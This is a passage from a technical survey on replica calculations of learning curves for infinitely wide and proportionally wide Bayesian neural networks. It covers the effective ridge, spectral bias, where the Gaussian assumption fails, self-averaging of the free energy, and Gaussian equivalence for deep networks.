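with eigenvalues ηⱼ ≥ 0. They are uncorrelated under p and have unit mean square. A random function from the prior is a sum of terms wⱼ√ηⱼ φⱼ(x), where the wⱼ are independent standard Gaussian variables. An infinitely wide network is therefore Bayesian linear regression on an infinite list of features, with the kernel determining the size of each. The target function has its own expansion, f⁰(x) = Σⱼ cⱼφⱼ(x). Its labels carry noise of variance Δ₀, which may differ from the variance Δ that the student assumes.

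For s replicas, let gᵃ = fᵃ(x) − y be the error of replica a on a random example. Averaging over datasets requires the average of exp(−Σₐ (gᵃ)²/2Δ) over one example, raised to the power n. Canatar and colleagues assume that the errors gᵃ are jointly Gaussian when x is random. The average over one example is then det(I + C/Δ)^(−1/2), where

Cᵃᵇ = Σⱼ (√ηⱼ wᵃⱼ − cⱼ)(√ηⱼ wᵇⱼ − cⱼ) + Δ₀.

The matrix C plays the role that the overlaps Q played in linear regression. The replica-symmetric ansatz, which is safe here because the energy is convex, gives it one value on the diagonal and another off the diagonal. At the saddle point, the difference between the two values is the posterior variance of the network's output at a random input. Adding Δ to it defines κ, the effective ridge, which satisfies

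κ = Δ + Σⱼ κηⱼ/(κ + nηⱼ).

As in linear regression, uncertainty about the other modes acts like extra label noise, so κ appears on both sides of the equation, which one can solve by iteration.

In the matched setting Δ₀ = Δ, and each cⱼ is a random draw with variance ηⱼ. The replica result for the average free energy then simplifies to

−E[ln Z] = (n/2)[ln(2πκ) + Δ/κ] + ½ Σⱼ ln(1 + nηⱼ/κ).

(In print, Canatar and colleagues have a factor n/2 in front of the log-determinant that becomes the last sum. Their preceding equations imply ½, and only ½ passes the check below.)

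For a general target, the test error in excess of the noise is

{ Σⱼ κ²cⱼ²/(κ + nηⱼ)² + Δ₀γ } / (1 − γ), with γ = Σⱼ nηⱼ²/(κ + nηⱼ)².

The first sum comes from the parts of the target that the network has not learned, and the term Δ₀γ comes from fitting the noise. The factor 1/(1 − γ) accounts for the variation between training sets. In the matched setting, the expression reduces to the posterior variance, κ − Δ, as expected, because the teacher is then statistically indistinguishable from a posterior sample.

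Linear regression provides a test of these formulas. Its kernel is x·x′/d, which for standard Gaussian inputs has d eigenfunctions, the components of x, all with eigenvalue 1/d. The equation for the effective ridge becomes

κ = Δ + κ/(κ + α₁).

With α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, this is κ² + 0.5κ − 1 = 0, so κ = 0.781 and the test error κ − Δ is 0.281. The three terms of the free energy, divided by d, are 1.590, 0.640 and 0.635, which sum to 2.866. Both the test error and the free energy match the direct calculation with overlaps.

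### Which parts of the target the network learns first

Averaged over datasets, the prediction contains a fraction nηⱼ/(κ + nηⱼ) of the target's component along φⱼ. The network has learned a mode well when nηⱼ is much larger than κ, so it learns modes with large eigenvalues from fewer examples. Canatar and colleagues prove from their formula that, without label noise, a mode with a larger eigenvalue has a smaller relative error at every n, which they call spectral bias. As a result, for a given kernel, if one target has more of its variance in the leading modes than another at every cutoff, it has a lower relative test error at every n. Comparing two kernels on the same target is harder because the eigenvalues change along with the coefficients.

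When the inputs are uniform on a sphere in d dimensions, with d large, spectral bias makes the network learn the target one polynomial degree at a time. The kernel of a fully connected network then depends only on the angle between inputs, and its eigenfunctions are spherical harmonics, polynomials grouped by degree. About dˡ/l! harmonics have degree l, and they share one eigenvalue, of order d⁻ˡ. Bordelon and colleagues find that when the number of examples n grows like dˡ, the network has already learned all degrees below l, is learning degree l, and has learned nothing about higher degrees. With d = 1,000, the linear part of the target requires on the order of a thousand examples, the quadratic part half a million, and the cubic part more than a hundred million.

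Before the network learns the higher degrees, their share of the target acts as additional label noise, because the network cannot distinguish it from randomness. Their eigenvalues also add to κ, so the effective ridge can be well above zero even if Δ is zero. This helps explain why a wide network can fit every training label exactly and still predict reasonably well.

Many kernels on real data have eigenvalues that fall off roughly as a power law. Bordelon and colleagues assume that ηⱼ falls like j⁻ᵇ and cⱼ² like j⁻ᵃ, and derive a test error proportional to n to the power −min(a − 1, 2b) without a ridge or label noise. A fixed ridge divides the exponent by b. For a = b = 2, the error falls like 1/n without the ridge and like 1/√n with it.

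More data can also make predictions worse if the student's noise model is wrong. In linear regression with n = d and a true noise variance of Δ₀ = 0.5, a student that assumes the correct variance has an excess error of 0.5, while one that assumes Δ = 0.01 has an excess error of 2.31. Always predicting zero would give an error of only 1. The second student assumes almost no noise, so it uses its d weights to fit the d noisy labels almost exactly. With more examples it averages over the noise again and its error comes back down, a pattern known as double descent. For equal eigenvalues, Canatar and colleagues find that the best ridge is Δ = Δ₀ at every sample size, as Bayes' rule would suggest.

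### Experiments with kernels and trained networks

Most of the experiments use the neural tangent kernel, which describes an infinitely wide network when gradient descent trains all its layers. It differs from the K above and corresponds to Δ = 0, but the replica formula applies to any kernel.

Bordelon and colleagues first tested targets made of spherical harmonics of a single degree. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 10,000 neurons on 30-dimensional inputs, and a four-layer network with 500 neurons per hidden layer. Both followed the predicted curves closely. The four-layer network needed more than 200 examples to learn a degree-2 target, and made no progress on a degree-4 target in the range they tested. For a Gaussian kernel in 20 dimensions with a small ridge, the error dropped sharply near n = 20 and n = 210, the numbers of linear and quadratic modes.

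The theory also worked on images, which are far from uniformly distributed on a sphere. On 8,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, the predicted total error agreed with that of both kernel regression and a trained three-layer network. Canatar and colleagues also compared two MNIST tasks, telling 0s from 1s and telling 8s from 9s, over 50 random training sets. The kernel's eigenvalues were very similar for the two tasks, but the 0–1 labels had more of their variance in the leading modes, and the error on that task fell faster, as the theory predicts. They also tested a Gaussian kernel on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. With added label noise of variance 0.5, the error rose to a peak before falling, and the theory reproduced the peak.

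To compute the eigenvalues and the coefficients cⱼ for a real dataset, both papers used all of its images and labels, including those outside the training set. The theory therefore explains the learning curve of a dataset that is already known, but doesn't predict the curve for a new one. The experiments measured errors rather than ln Z, so they test the average free energy only through its derivatives.

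Canatar and colleagues trained networks with up to 50,000 hidden neurons on a linear target with 25 inputs. The networks matched the kernel prediction up to a certain number of examples, then departed from it because their width was finite. This is expected, since the derivation takes the width k to infinity before the number of examples n becomes large.

### Earlier approximations to the same curves

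Peter Sollich had studied learning curves for Gaussian processes since the late 1990s without using replicas. His method, as Bordelon and colleagues present it, tracks how the posterior covariance changes when one more example arrives. The exact change is a ratio whose numerator and denominator both depend on the new input. Sollich averages the two separately and treats n as continuous, which gives a partial differential equation. Its solution contains the same κ as the replica calculation and leads to the same learning curve. The agreement is reassuring, but both derivations neglect how much the network's uncertainty varies from one input to another, so both could fail in the same cases.

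Dörthe Malzahn and Manfred Opper used replicas in 2001. Ringel and colleagues describe a similar approach, in which the number of examples follows a Poisson distribution with mean n instead of being fixed. This number differs from n by about √n, which hardly matters for large n. With this change, the average over datasets takes the form of an exponential, and the replicas become interacting random functions that can be treated with the standard approximations of field theory.

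Omry Cohen, Or Malka and Zohar Ringel used this approach for wide neural networks, expanding in powers of 1/n at a fixed ridge. To lowest order, κ equals Δ, so the network in the linear-regression example would learn a fraction 2/2.5 = 0.8 of each target coefficient. The next term reduces this to 0.736, and the full replica formula gives 0.719. Canatar and colleagues show that the expansion follows from their formula when κ − Δ is small. They also point out that the expansion breaks down as Δ goes to zero and that, to the order calculated, it omits the variation of the prediction between training sets, which causes double descent.

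For a small ridge, Ringel and colleagues instead describe a renormalization method that integrates out the modes one at a time, starting from the smallest eigenvalue. Each mode that the data cannot resolve adds its eigenvalue to the ridge for the remaining modes. The same happens in the equation for κ, where a mode with nηⱼ much smaller than κ contributes about ηⱼ.

### Where the Gaussian assumption fails

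The weakest step in the replica calculation is the assumption that the errors gᵃ are jointly Gaussian over random inputs. Canatar and colleagues justify it by noting that each error is a sum over many uncorrelated eigenfunctions, but the central limit theorem requires something close to independence, which uncorrelated variables need not have. The assumption holds exactly for linear regression with Gaussian inputs. It is plausible in high dimensions, because each eigenfunction combines many components of the input x. But if x is a single number, all the eigenfunctions depend on that number and may be large at the same place. The learned coefficient of one eigenfunction can then depend on the target's coefficients for others.

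Tomasini, Sclocchi and Wyart (2022), in *Failure and success of the spectral bias prediction for Kernel Ridge Regression*, constructed a one-dimensional example in which the true learning curve can be derived rigorously. The target is the sign of x, the labels are noiseless, and the kernel decays exponentially with the distance between inputs. The input density vanishes like |x|^χ near the boundary at x = 0, to imitate the gap between classes in real data.

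As the ridge goes to zero, the prediction crosses from −1 to +1 between the two training points closest to the boundary, one on each side. Nearly all the error comes from test points in this gap. The probability of landing there is about 1/n, so the test error falls like 1/n for every χ. The replica formula instead gives an exponent of −2(1 + χ)/(2 + χ), which is −4/3 for χ = 1, so it underestimates the error by a factor that grows without limit as n increases. The error is not self-averaging, because it depends on the positions of just two training points, however large n is.

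A large enough ridge fixes this, because the prediction near the boundary then averages over many training points. Tomasini and colleagues find that the replica formula works when the ridge Δ is much larger than n^(−1/(1+χ)) and fails when it is much smaller. Their simulations, averaged over 200 training sets, confirmed the crossover. Since the threshold shrinks as n grows, the formula works for a Bayesian network with a fixed noise variance once n is large enough.

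The replica prediction also becomes more accurate in high dimension. With d-dimensional data and no ridge, scaling arguments give a true error exponent of −(1 + χ)/(d + χ), while the replica prediction is −(1 + 1/d)(1 + χ)/(1 + d + χ). For χ = 1, the true and predicted exponents are −1 and −1.33 in one dimension, and −0.182 and −0.183 in ten. Simulations in two dimensions supported the scaling.

Tomasini and colleagues also fitted their model to CIFAR-10, with its ten classes merged into two, using an effective dimension of 35 and χ = 1.5. At a small ridge, predictions near the class boundary still varied considerably between training sets, even for the largest n. But with these parameters, the two exponents differ by only about 0.1%. The replica formula can therefore predict the test error on images accurately even though its assumptions fail near the boundary.

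### Why this limit learns no features

The labels appear in −ln Z only through yᵀ(K + ΔI)⁻¹y, and the recursion determines K without using them. Helias and colleagues therefore describe the network's internal representations as independent of the training target. In effect, training changes only how the readout combines the hidden neurons.

The reason is again a competition between energy and entropy. For given inner weights W and a Gaussian prior on the readout, the labels have covariance K_W + ΔI, where K_W(x, x′) is the average of σ(hᵢ(x))σ(hᵢ(x′)) over the k neurons. Under the prior, K_W is within about 1/√k of K. A kernel better suited to the task would raise the log-likelihood, but only by an amount of order n for n labels. Shifting an average over k independent neurons by a fixed amount lowers the log-prior probability by an amount of order k. When k is much larger than n, this decrease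 exceeds any possible gain in log-likelihood, so the kernel does not move, but it can adapt to the data once k and n are comparable.

This inflexibility increases the number of examples needed when the target has a simple hidden structure. Suppose the teacher is a single neuron, σ(w·x/√d). A student that could align one of its neurons with the teacher's would only have to determine d numbers. The infinitely wide student has to learn the same function degree by degree, and needs about d²/2 examples for the quadratic part and d³/6 for the cubic part. Ringel and colleagues note that real networks often perform best at a finite width and get worse when made wider.

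## Why is one dataset's free energy close to the average?

The replica method gives the average of ln Z over random datasets, but a network is trained on only one. The average is a good guide to that dataset's free energy if nearly every large dataset has almost the same free energy per example, F = −(1/n) ln Z. F is self-averaging if, for any tolerance ε > 0, the probability that F differs from its mean by more than ε goes to zero as n grows. By Chebyshev's inequality, this probability is at most Var(F)/ε², so it is enough to prove that the variance of F goes to zero as n grows.

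Self-averaging of F is not equivalent to concentration of the kernel or of the overlaps. The hidden layer's kernel concentrates as the width k grows, meaning that almost every draw of the weights gives nearly the same kernel. But even in an infinitely wide network, where the kernel is fixed, F still varies between small datasets. The overlaps between posterior samples concentrate if replica symmetry holds, but F can be self-averaging when they don't. As Barbier (2019) points out in *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian inference*, the free energy of a spin glass is self-averaging even at low temperature, where the overlap is not.

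### Concentration of the kernel

The kernel K_W for given inner weights W is an average over k hidden neurons. These are independent under the prior, so the variance of the kernel is that of a single neuron's term divided by k. With a linear activation each term is a product of two Gaussian variables, and the formula that Baglioni and colleagues give for such averages is exact:

Var K_W(x, x′) = [K(x, x′)² + K(x, x)K(x′, x′)] / k.

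For two inputs of squared length d at an angle of 60 degrees, the kernel has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 1.25/k, where k is the number of neurons. Its standard deviation is 0.079 for 200 neurons and 0.011 for 10,000.

In a deeper network, fluctuations in one layer pass to the next. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (Camilli, Tieplova and colleagues, 2025) bounds them layer by layer for random Gaussian inputs and an odd activation. The squared length of a hidden representation, divided by the width of its layer, concentrates around a constant. The inner product of the representations of two different inputs, divided by the same width, is typically at most of order 1/√m, where m is the smallest of the input dimension and the widths up to that layer. A single narrow layer can therefore weaken the concentration in every later layer.

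Even when every entry of the kernel concentrates, the n × n matrix of kernel values may not. For n orthogonal inputs of squared length d and a linear activation, K is the identity matrix, and each entry of K_W differs from the corresponding entry of K by only about 1/√k. But the n² differences together spread the eigenvalues of K_W from about (1 − √(n/k))² to (1 + √(n/k))². This range is 0.81 to 1.21 for n = k/100, and 0 to 4 for n = k. At a width of 10,000, K_W is therefore fairly close to K for 100 examples but not for 10,000, which is why the kernel limit requires k to be much larger than n.

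Theorems on the Gaussian-process limit often avoid this difficulty by fixing a finite set of inputs before k grows. For a fixed dataset with Gaussian label noise, Z is the prior average of a bounded, continuous function of the n outputs, so it converges to its Gaussian-process value whenever the joint prior distribution of the outputs does. *Priors in Bayesian Deep Learning* (2021) reports that the posterior also converges to its Gaussian-process counterpart under mild conditions. *Lifting Finite-Sample Gaussian Approximation of Wide Neural Networks to Functional Convergence* (2026) notes that the rate of convergence in the width is less well understood than the limit.

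### An infinitely wide network with few examples

Now let k be infinite, so that the kernel is completely fixed, and keep n finite. Dividing the Gaussian-process free energy by n gives, with C = K + ΔI,

F = (1/2n) yᵀC⁻¹y + (1/2n) ln det(2πC).

Given the inputs, only the first term is random. In the matched setting the labels have covariance C, so y = C^(1/2)g, where g is a vector of n independent standard Gaussian variables. Then yᵀC⁻¹y is the sum of the squares of the components of g, which has a chi-squared distribution with n degrees of freedom, mean n and variance 2n. The standard deviation of F is therefore

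√(2n)/(2n) = 1/√(2n),

whatever the kernel, the depth or the noise level. For a single example it is 0.71, even though the network is infinitely wide. With 50 examples it is 0.1, and the first term lies between 0.32 and 0.71 for 95% of datasets. With 5,000 examples the standard deviation is 0.01 and the range narrows to between 0.48 and 0.52.

The inputs also vary between datasets, which changes the determinant. This adds very little variation to F, because the eigenvalues of a large random covariance matrix are much more evenly spaced than independent random numbers would be. In the linear-regression example with α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, random matrix theory shows that ½ ln det C has a standard deviation of about 0.39, however large n is. At n = 50, this contributes a standard deviation of 0.008 to F, compared with 0.1 from the labels.

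In the matched setting, the average of F is the entropy of the labels per example, so self-averaging means that nearly all datasets have a probability density of roughly exp(−n × entropy per example). This is the asymptotic equipartition property from information theory, which underlies data compression.

### Why Z itself does not concentrate

The rough equality holds only on a logarithmic scale. The standard deviation of ln Z is √(n/2), which grows with n while the standard deviation of F shrinks. For 5,000 examples it is 50, so a dataset whose ln Z is one standard deviation above the mean has a Z about e⁵⁰, or 5 × 10²¹, times the typical value. For given inputs, the chi-squared distribution gives exactly E[Z²]/E[Z]² = (4/3)^(n/2). This ratio would approach 1 if Z were self-averaging.

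| Examples n | Standard deviation of F | Standard deviation of ln Z | E[Z²]/E[Z]² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.15 |
| 50 | 0.1 | 5 | about 1,300 |
| 5,000 | 0.01 | 50 | about 10³¹² |

In ln Z, a factor of e⁵⁰ is only an additive 50, which is small next to a total in the thousands.

### The effect of a single example

Outside the Gaussian case there is no exact distribution for F, but a general argument shows why it concentrates. With the teacher fixed, the n examples are independent. If we replace one of them, (x, y), with a fresh example, the other n − 1 examples, D′, stay the same. By the chain rule, ln Z is the log-evidence of D′ plus ln P(y | x, D′), the network's log-prediction for y. The replacement changes only the second term, so it can change ln Z by at most the difference between the network's best and worst possible log-predictions.

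Suppose the labels are binary and the student assumes that a fraction p of them are flipped at random. Any weights then give either label a probability of at least p and at most 1 − p, and so does the posterior average. A swap changes ln Z by at most c = ln((1 − p)/p). The bounded-difference inequality for functions of n independent variables gives

Var(F) ≤ c²/(4n),

and McDiarmid's inequality bounds the probability of a deviation larger than ε by 2 exp(−2nε²/c²). For p = 0.1 and n = 5,000, the standard deviation of F is at most 0.016, and the probability of a deviation above 0.05 is about 1%. This holds for any depth, width, prior and source of independent data, including data that violate the student's assumptions.

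With Gaussian label noise, a label can be arbitrarily surprising, so no such c exists. The Efron–Stein inequality needs only a finite mean square:

Var(ln Z) ≤ ½ Σᵢ E[(ln Z − ln Z⁽ⁱ⁾)²],

where Z⁽ⁱ⁾ is the partition function after replacing example i by an independent copy. *Mutual Information for the Stochastic Block Model by the Adaptive Interpolation Method* (2019) uses this inequality for the free energy of a model of communities in networks. Here it means that Var(F) is at most v/n, where v is the average variance of ln P(y | x, D′) for a fresh example. In the matched Gaussian process in high dimension, v is at most about ½, which leads to the same 1/(2n) as the exact calculation.

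The Gaussian–Poincaré inequality, Var(g) ≤ E[|∇g|²], applies to a smooth function g of independent standard Gaussian variables. It is convenient when the inputs, the noise and the teacher's weights are all Gaussian, because derivatives of ln Z are posterior averages.

The argument so far holds the teacher fixed. If the teacher is random, the variance of F also includes the variance, between teachers, of each teacher's average F. More examples may not remove this variation. With binary labels, for instance, a teacher with unusually large weights can produce less noisy labels, which lowers every example's contribution to the free energy. The teacher's effect vanishes as d grows because the teacher has many weights, whose fluctuations average out. In the linear-regression example, the average of F depends on the teacher only through the mean square of its weights, and variation in that mean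 square accounts for about a quarter of the variance of F.

### Theorems for neural networks

Camilli and colleagues prove for a deep network in the matched setting that

Var(F) ≤ C (1/n + 1/m),

where m is now the smallest of the input dimension and all the hidden widths, and C does not depend on these sizes. Their conditions are as follows:

- The inputs and all the weights are independent standard Gaussian variables.
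- The labels include Gaussian noise of variance Δ > 0.
- The activation and the function that turns the network's output into a label are odd and twice differentiable, with bounded first and second derivatives.
- The layers grow in proportion to one another.

Activations such as tanh and erf satisfy the theorem's conditions. The theorem does not cover ReLU, which sets negative inputs to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, because ReLU is not odd and its slope jumps at zero. The theorem does not restrict how fast n grows, so it also covers datasets with about as many examples as weights.

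The proof splits the randomness into three parts. It first varies the inputs and label noise. Each noise variable changes ln Z by an amount of order one. Each of an input's d components changes ln Z by only order 1/√d, because the activation has a bounded slope, so their squared effects also sum to order one. The Gaussian–Poincaré inequality bounds the variance of ln Z by the expected sum of these squared effects over all n examples, which is of order n. Dividing by n² shows that the variance of (ln Z)/n is at most of order 1/n. The second step uses bounded differences for any further randomness in the labels, and again gives 1/n.

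The third step, which concerns the teacher's weights, is the hardest. Estimating the squared derivatives directly gives a bound that does not shrink. Camilli and colleagues improve it by first averaging over the data and then integrating by parts with respect to the inputs. Terms then cancel, and the bound falls to order 1/m. Several estimates involve averages over the student's posterior. Because teacher and student match, one can use the Nishimori identity to replace a posterior sample with the teacher, whose weights are Gaussian and easy to control.

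*Fundamental limits of overparametrized shallow neural networks for supervised learning* (Camilli, Tieplova and Barbier, 2023) proves an earlier bound for one hidden layer, C(1/n + 1/d), which does not include the width k. A narrow hidden layer therefore does not prevent concentration, at least when the teacher's readout weights are held fixed, as they are in this theorem. The theorem also requires a bounded output function, which excludes plain regression unless one clips the output at some large value.

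For a single neuron, the conditions are weaker. The proof by Barbier and colleagues for generalized linear models allows Δ = 0 if the labels are whole numbers. *Variational Bounds for Perceptron Learning from Structured Data* (2026) proves self-averaging for a perceptron with structured data. It uses a discrete version of the Poincaré inequality for the binary labels, and allows any weight distribution that satisfies such an inequality with a constant independent of the dimension. In *Strong replica symmetry in high-dimensional optimal Bayesian inference*, Barbier and Panchenko (2020) assume self-averaging in their general theory, and say one can verify it when the unknown weights are independent and the data are independent given the weights.

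None of these theorems gives a useful numerical value for C, so we cannot use them to calculate how many examples we need. The chi-squared calculation suggests that a few thousand are enough for an accuracy of 0.01 in F, at least when the student's noise model is right.

### Where concentration weakens

**Heavy-tailed noise.** If the student assumes Gaussian noise, the log-probability of a label contains the squared prediction error, and the Efron–Stein bound is finite only if the true noise has a finite fourth moment. If the true noise follows Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, its variance is finite but its fourth moment is infinite, and the fluctuations of F shrink only like n^(−1/3). For Cauchy noise, whose variance is infinite, the typical size of F grows in proportion to n, and the few largest errors determine its value.

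The problem comes from the mismatch between the Cauchy noise and the student's Gaussian likelihood, not from the heavy tail alone. A student with a Cauchy likelihood assigns a large error z a log-probability of about −2 ln |z| instead of −z²/2. If that student also had the exact function, the standard deviation of F would be π/√(3n), or 0.026 for 5,000 examples, which is about two and a half times the Gaussian value.

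The constants in the proofs generally get worse as the noise level Δ shrinks toward zero. The 2023 proof for one hidden layer bounds derivatives of the log-likelihood that contain 1/Δ and 1/Δ². *Information theoretic limits of learning a sparse rule* (2020) gives an error bound for the replica formula that contains powers of the output function divided by √Δ. This dependence on Δ is partly an artefact of the proof method, since the free energy's standard deviation in the matched Gaussian process is 1/√(2n) for every positive Δ.

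A student that underestimates the noise has larger fluctuations. In linear regression with n = 2d, suppose the true noise variance is 0.5 and the student assumes 0.01. The d weights can fit only half of the n noise components, and the rest have 50 times the variance the student assumes. The standard deviation of F is then about 25/√n, which is 0.35 for 5,000 examples. Reducing it to 0.01 would take more than six million examples.

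The contrast between matched and unmatched data is sharper in noiseless classification. When a perceptron has to fit coin-flip labels exactly, the average of ln Z is minus infinity for every n > d, because sometimes no weights fit the labels and Z = 0. For d = 100 and n = 101, the probability of this is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. Almost every dataset then has a finite free energy, but the average is infinite. Allowing a small probability of flipped labels, as in the earlier example, makes the average finite.

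With a matched teacher, the teacher's own weights always fit the labels. Very surprising labels are also rare, because when the network gives a label probability q, that label appears a fraction q of the time. For two classes, the mean square of the log-prediction is therefore at most the maximum of q ln² q + (1 − q) ln²(1 − q) over q, which is about 0.56. The Efron–Stein inequality then bounds the variance of F for a given teacher, averaged over teachers, by 0.57/n, even without label noise.

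The variance bounds for F also hold at a discontinuous phase transition, but the test error can still vary greatly between datasets. Suppose that two separate groups of weights, one that predicts well and one that predicts badly, contribute Z₁ and Z₂ to the partition function. The group with the larger contribution dominates the posterior. Suppose also that the free energy per example of the group that predicts well is lower by 0.01 on average, and that this difference has a Gaussian distribution across datasets with a standard deviation of 0.01. Then the group that predicts badly dominates for about one dataset in six. F is nearly the same whichever group dominates, because it depends mainly on the larger contribution. As n grows, the range of parameters where the dominant group varies between datasets shrinks, typically like 1/√n.

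The sparse-rule paper gives an extreme example, a single neuron with very few non-zero weights, all of the same magnitude. As the number of examples grows, the limiting error in the weights stays at its no-data value until a threshold, then drops to zero. The paper's proof that the error converges does not cover such thresholds. The proof for one hidden layer has the same restriction, because it obtains the test error by differentiating an information quantity, and the limit of that quantity may not be differentiable at a transition.

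### What the average means for a real dataset

A real dataset is fixed, so the average is over other datasets that we could have collected from the same source. The swapping argument requires independent examples but no teacher network, so it applies to photographs as well as Gaussian vectors. It shows that a second dataset of the same size from the same source would probably give nearly the same free energy per example.

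A replica formula can still give the wrong value even when one dataset's free energy F is close to the average. A formula for Gaussian inputs and a random teacher predicts the typical F for that kind of data, which may be quite different from the typical F for photographs. The difference does not shrink as n grows, because it comes from the wrong distribution and not from an unlucky sample. To predict F for a real dataset, the theory must include the features of the data that affect F, such as the kernel eigenvalues and target coefficients in the theory of Canatar and colleagues. Alternatively, a theory can use the given inputs and labels without averaging over datasets, as Baglioni and colleagues do.

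With enough data, we can measure the fluctuations directly. The 60,000 training images of MNIST can be split into twelve separate sets of 5,000, and the spread of F across these sets estimates its standard deviation at n = 5,000. In simulations with a teacher, Barbier and colleagues similarly show the standard deviation of the test error over ten draws of the teacher and training set.

Independence is often the least realistic condition, since neighbouring frames of a video or repeated scans of one patient are not independent. If the examples come in groups of ten near-copies, only n/10 groups are independent, and replacing a whole group can change ln Z ten times as much as replacing one example. The bounded-difference estimate of the variance is then ten times larger. For the free energy per example, this is the same as having a tenth as many independent examples.

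## What changes when width, input dimension and data grow together?

In the kernel limit, the width k is so much larger than the number of examples n that the hidden layers cannot adapt to the labels. In the proportional regime, the input dimension d, k and n grow in fixed ratios, so the prior's penalty for adapting is comparable to the possible gain in fit. However, there are still far fewer examples than the kd inner weights. For a matched student with Gaussian inputs, the free energy equals that of linear regression with extra label noise and does not depend on the width. The width matters when the labels are not typical of the student's prior. The network then changes the overall scale of its kernel.

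### One hidden layer as a noisy linear neuron

The replica calculation for linear regression relied on the replicas' outputs being jointly Gaussian on a random input. Cui and colleagues extend it to networks with hidden layers by splitting each activation into a linear part and a remainder. For unit-variance weights and a standard Gaussian input x, the input to a hidden neuron, h = w·x/√d, is Gaussian with variance 1. Write

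σ(h) = μh + remainder, with μ = E[hσ(h)].

This choice of μ makes the remainder uncorrelated with h. Its variance is ν = E[σ(h)²] − μ².

Now take two neurons whose weights have overlap c. Their linear parts have covariance μ²c. If σ is odd, like tanh, their remainders have a covariance of order c³. Unrelated weight vectors have overlaps of order 1/√d, so c³ is of order d^(−3/2). Even if all k² pairs of neurons contributed with the same sign, the remainders would change the covariance of two outputs by only about k/d^(3/2), which vanishes. A neuron's remainder is of course fully correlated with itself, so the outputs of replicas a and b have covariance

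E[λᵃλᵇ] = μ²Qᵃᵇ, plus ν if a = b,

with Qᵃᵇ = uᵃ·uᵇ/d and u = Wᵀv/√k.

The vector u contains the weights that remain when μh replaces σ(h) throughout the network, and it has only d components. Under the prior, these components are nearly independent Gaussians with unit variance, like the weights in linear regression.

This argument needs two assumptions. One is that the outputs are jointly Gaussian. Gaussian equivalence theorems show this for inner weights drawn at random, but they do not apply directly to posterior weights, which depend on the data. In the matched setting, however, a posterior sample averaged over datasets has the same distribution as the teacher's weights, by the Nishimori identity, so each replica on its own is as random as the theorems require.

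The other assumption is that the student does not specialise. If a student neuron had an overlap of order one with a teacher neuron, their remainders would be correlated too, and ν would also enter the covariance between different replicas. Cui and colleagues conjecture that all such overlaps stay of order 1/√d. They argue by analogy with committee machines, where specialisation requires n/d to be at least of order k, whereas in the proportional regime n/d stays fixed while k grows. Counting information leads to the same conclusion, because the noisy labels carry information of order n and aligning most of the neurons would require order kd. A few neurons might still align, but each contributes only a fraction 1/k of the output's variance.

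With these assumptions and replica symmetry, the rest of the calculation is the same as for linear regression:

E[ln Z]/d → −qr/2 + [r − ln(1 + r)]/2 − (α₁/2)[ln 2π(Δ + ν + μ²(1 − q)) + 1].

Only the variance inside the logarithm has changed. The saddle-point equations are r = α₁μ²/(Δ + ν + μ²(1 − q)) and q = r/(1 + r). (In print, the main text of Cui and colleagues has an extra factor ½ in the equation for q. Their appendix does not have it, and with it q could never exceed ½.)

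This is the free entropy of a linear model with labels y = μ u·x/√d plus Gaussian noise of variance Δ + ν. The remainder is a deterministic function of x, but the student has too few examples to learn it, so it acts as noise.

The formula does not contain the ratio γ = k/d. It is identical to the kernel-limit result for a kernel with d eigenvalues equal to μ²/d and a total variance of ν in modes too fine to learn. To leading order, a matched student of finite width therefore predicts as well as the corresponding Gaussian process.

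### Several layers and the sign activation

For deeper networks, Cui and colleagues repeat the split at every layer, treating the activations that enter each layer as Gaussian. Let tₗ be the variance of the inputs to the neurons in layer l, with t₁ = 1. For a Gaussian variable h of variance tₗ,

tₗ₊₁ = E[σ(h)²], μₗ = E[hσ(h)]/tₗ, νₗ = tₗ₊₁ − μₗ²tₗ.

Each later layer multiplies the variance of an earlier remainder by its own μ². The equivalent linear model therefore has signal variance ρ = μ₁²μ₂²…μ_L² and residual variance

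R = ν_L + ν_{L−1}μ_L² + … + ν₁μ₂²…μ_L².

The sum ρ + R is the total variance of the teacher's output before label noise.

The recursion is easy to solve for the sign activation. The square of sign(h) is always 1, so every tₗ is 1. Since E[h sign(h)] = E|h| = √(2/π), every μₗ² is 2/π = 0.637 and every νₗ is 0.363. The linear share of the output variance is (2/π)^L. For three hidden layers it is 0.258, and the recursion gives a residual of 0.3634 × (1 + 0.6366 + 0.4053) = 0.742, which equals 1 − 0.258.

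| Hidden layers L | Linear share ρ | Residual R | Excess test error at α₁ = 2, Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (linear regression) | 1 | 0 | 0.281 |
| 1 | 0.637 | 0.363 | 0.668 |
| 2 | 0.405 | 0.595 | 0.848 |
| 3 | 0.258 | 0.742 | 0.932 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess error of 1, so with two examples per input dimension the student learns very little about a three-layer sign teacher. Increasing α₁ reduces the error to no lower than R. In classification, where the label is the sign of the teacher's output, the corresponding minimum error rates are 21% for one hidden layer and 33% for three, even without label noise.

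The free energy also shows how much of what the student learns is useless for prediction. For one hidden layer, with α₁ = 2 and Δ = 0.5, the free entropy is −3.101 per input dimension. Flipping its sign and subtracting the entropy of the label noise gives a mutual information of 0.956 nats per input dimension between the teacher's weights and the dataset. In the equivalent linear model, 0.410 nats of this is about the vector u. The other 0.546 nats is about the values of the remainder at the training inputs, which don't help predict its value at a new input.

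The Gaussian assumption is harder to justify for deep networks than for networks with one hidden layer, so Cui and colleagues tested it numerically. With three and nine hidden layers, and either tanh or sign activations, the output distribution approached a Gaussian as d increased from 10 to about 1,000. They also compared the predicted covariances of the neurons in the fourth and seventh layers with estimates from 100,000 random inputs at d = 500. The relative squared difference was about 0.5% for tanh and 0.8% for sign.

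### Why ridge regression is optimal

The equivalent model is linear, with Gaussian weights and Gaussian noise, so its posterior mean is the solution of ridge regression. This minimizes

Σₘ (yₘ − w·xₘ/√d)² + λ|w|², with λ = (Δ + R)/ρ.

The best λ is the ratio of noise to signal, counting the nonlinear remainder as noise. For a sign teacher with one hidden layer and noiseless labels, it is 0.571, all of which comes from the nonlinear remainder. By this argument, no algorithm, even one using a deep network, can beat a well-tuned linear fit when n grows only in proportion to d.

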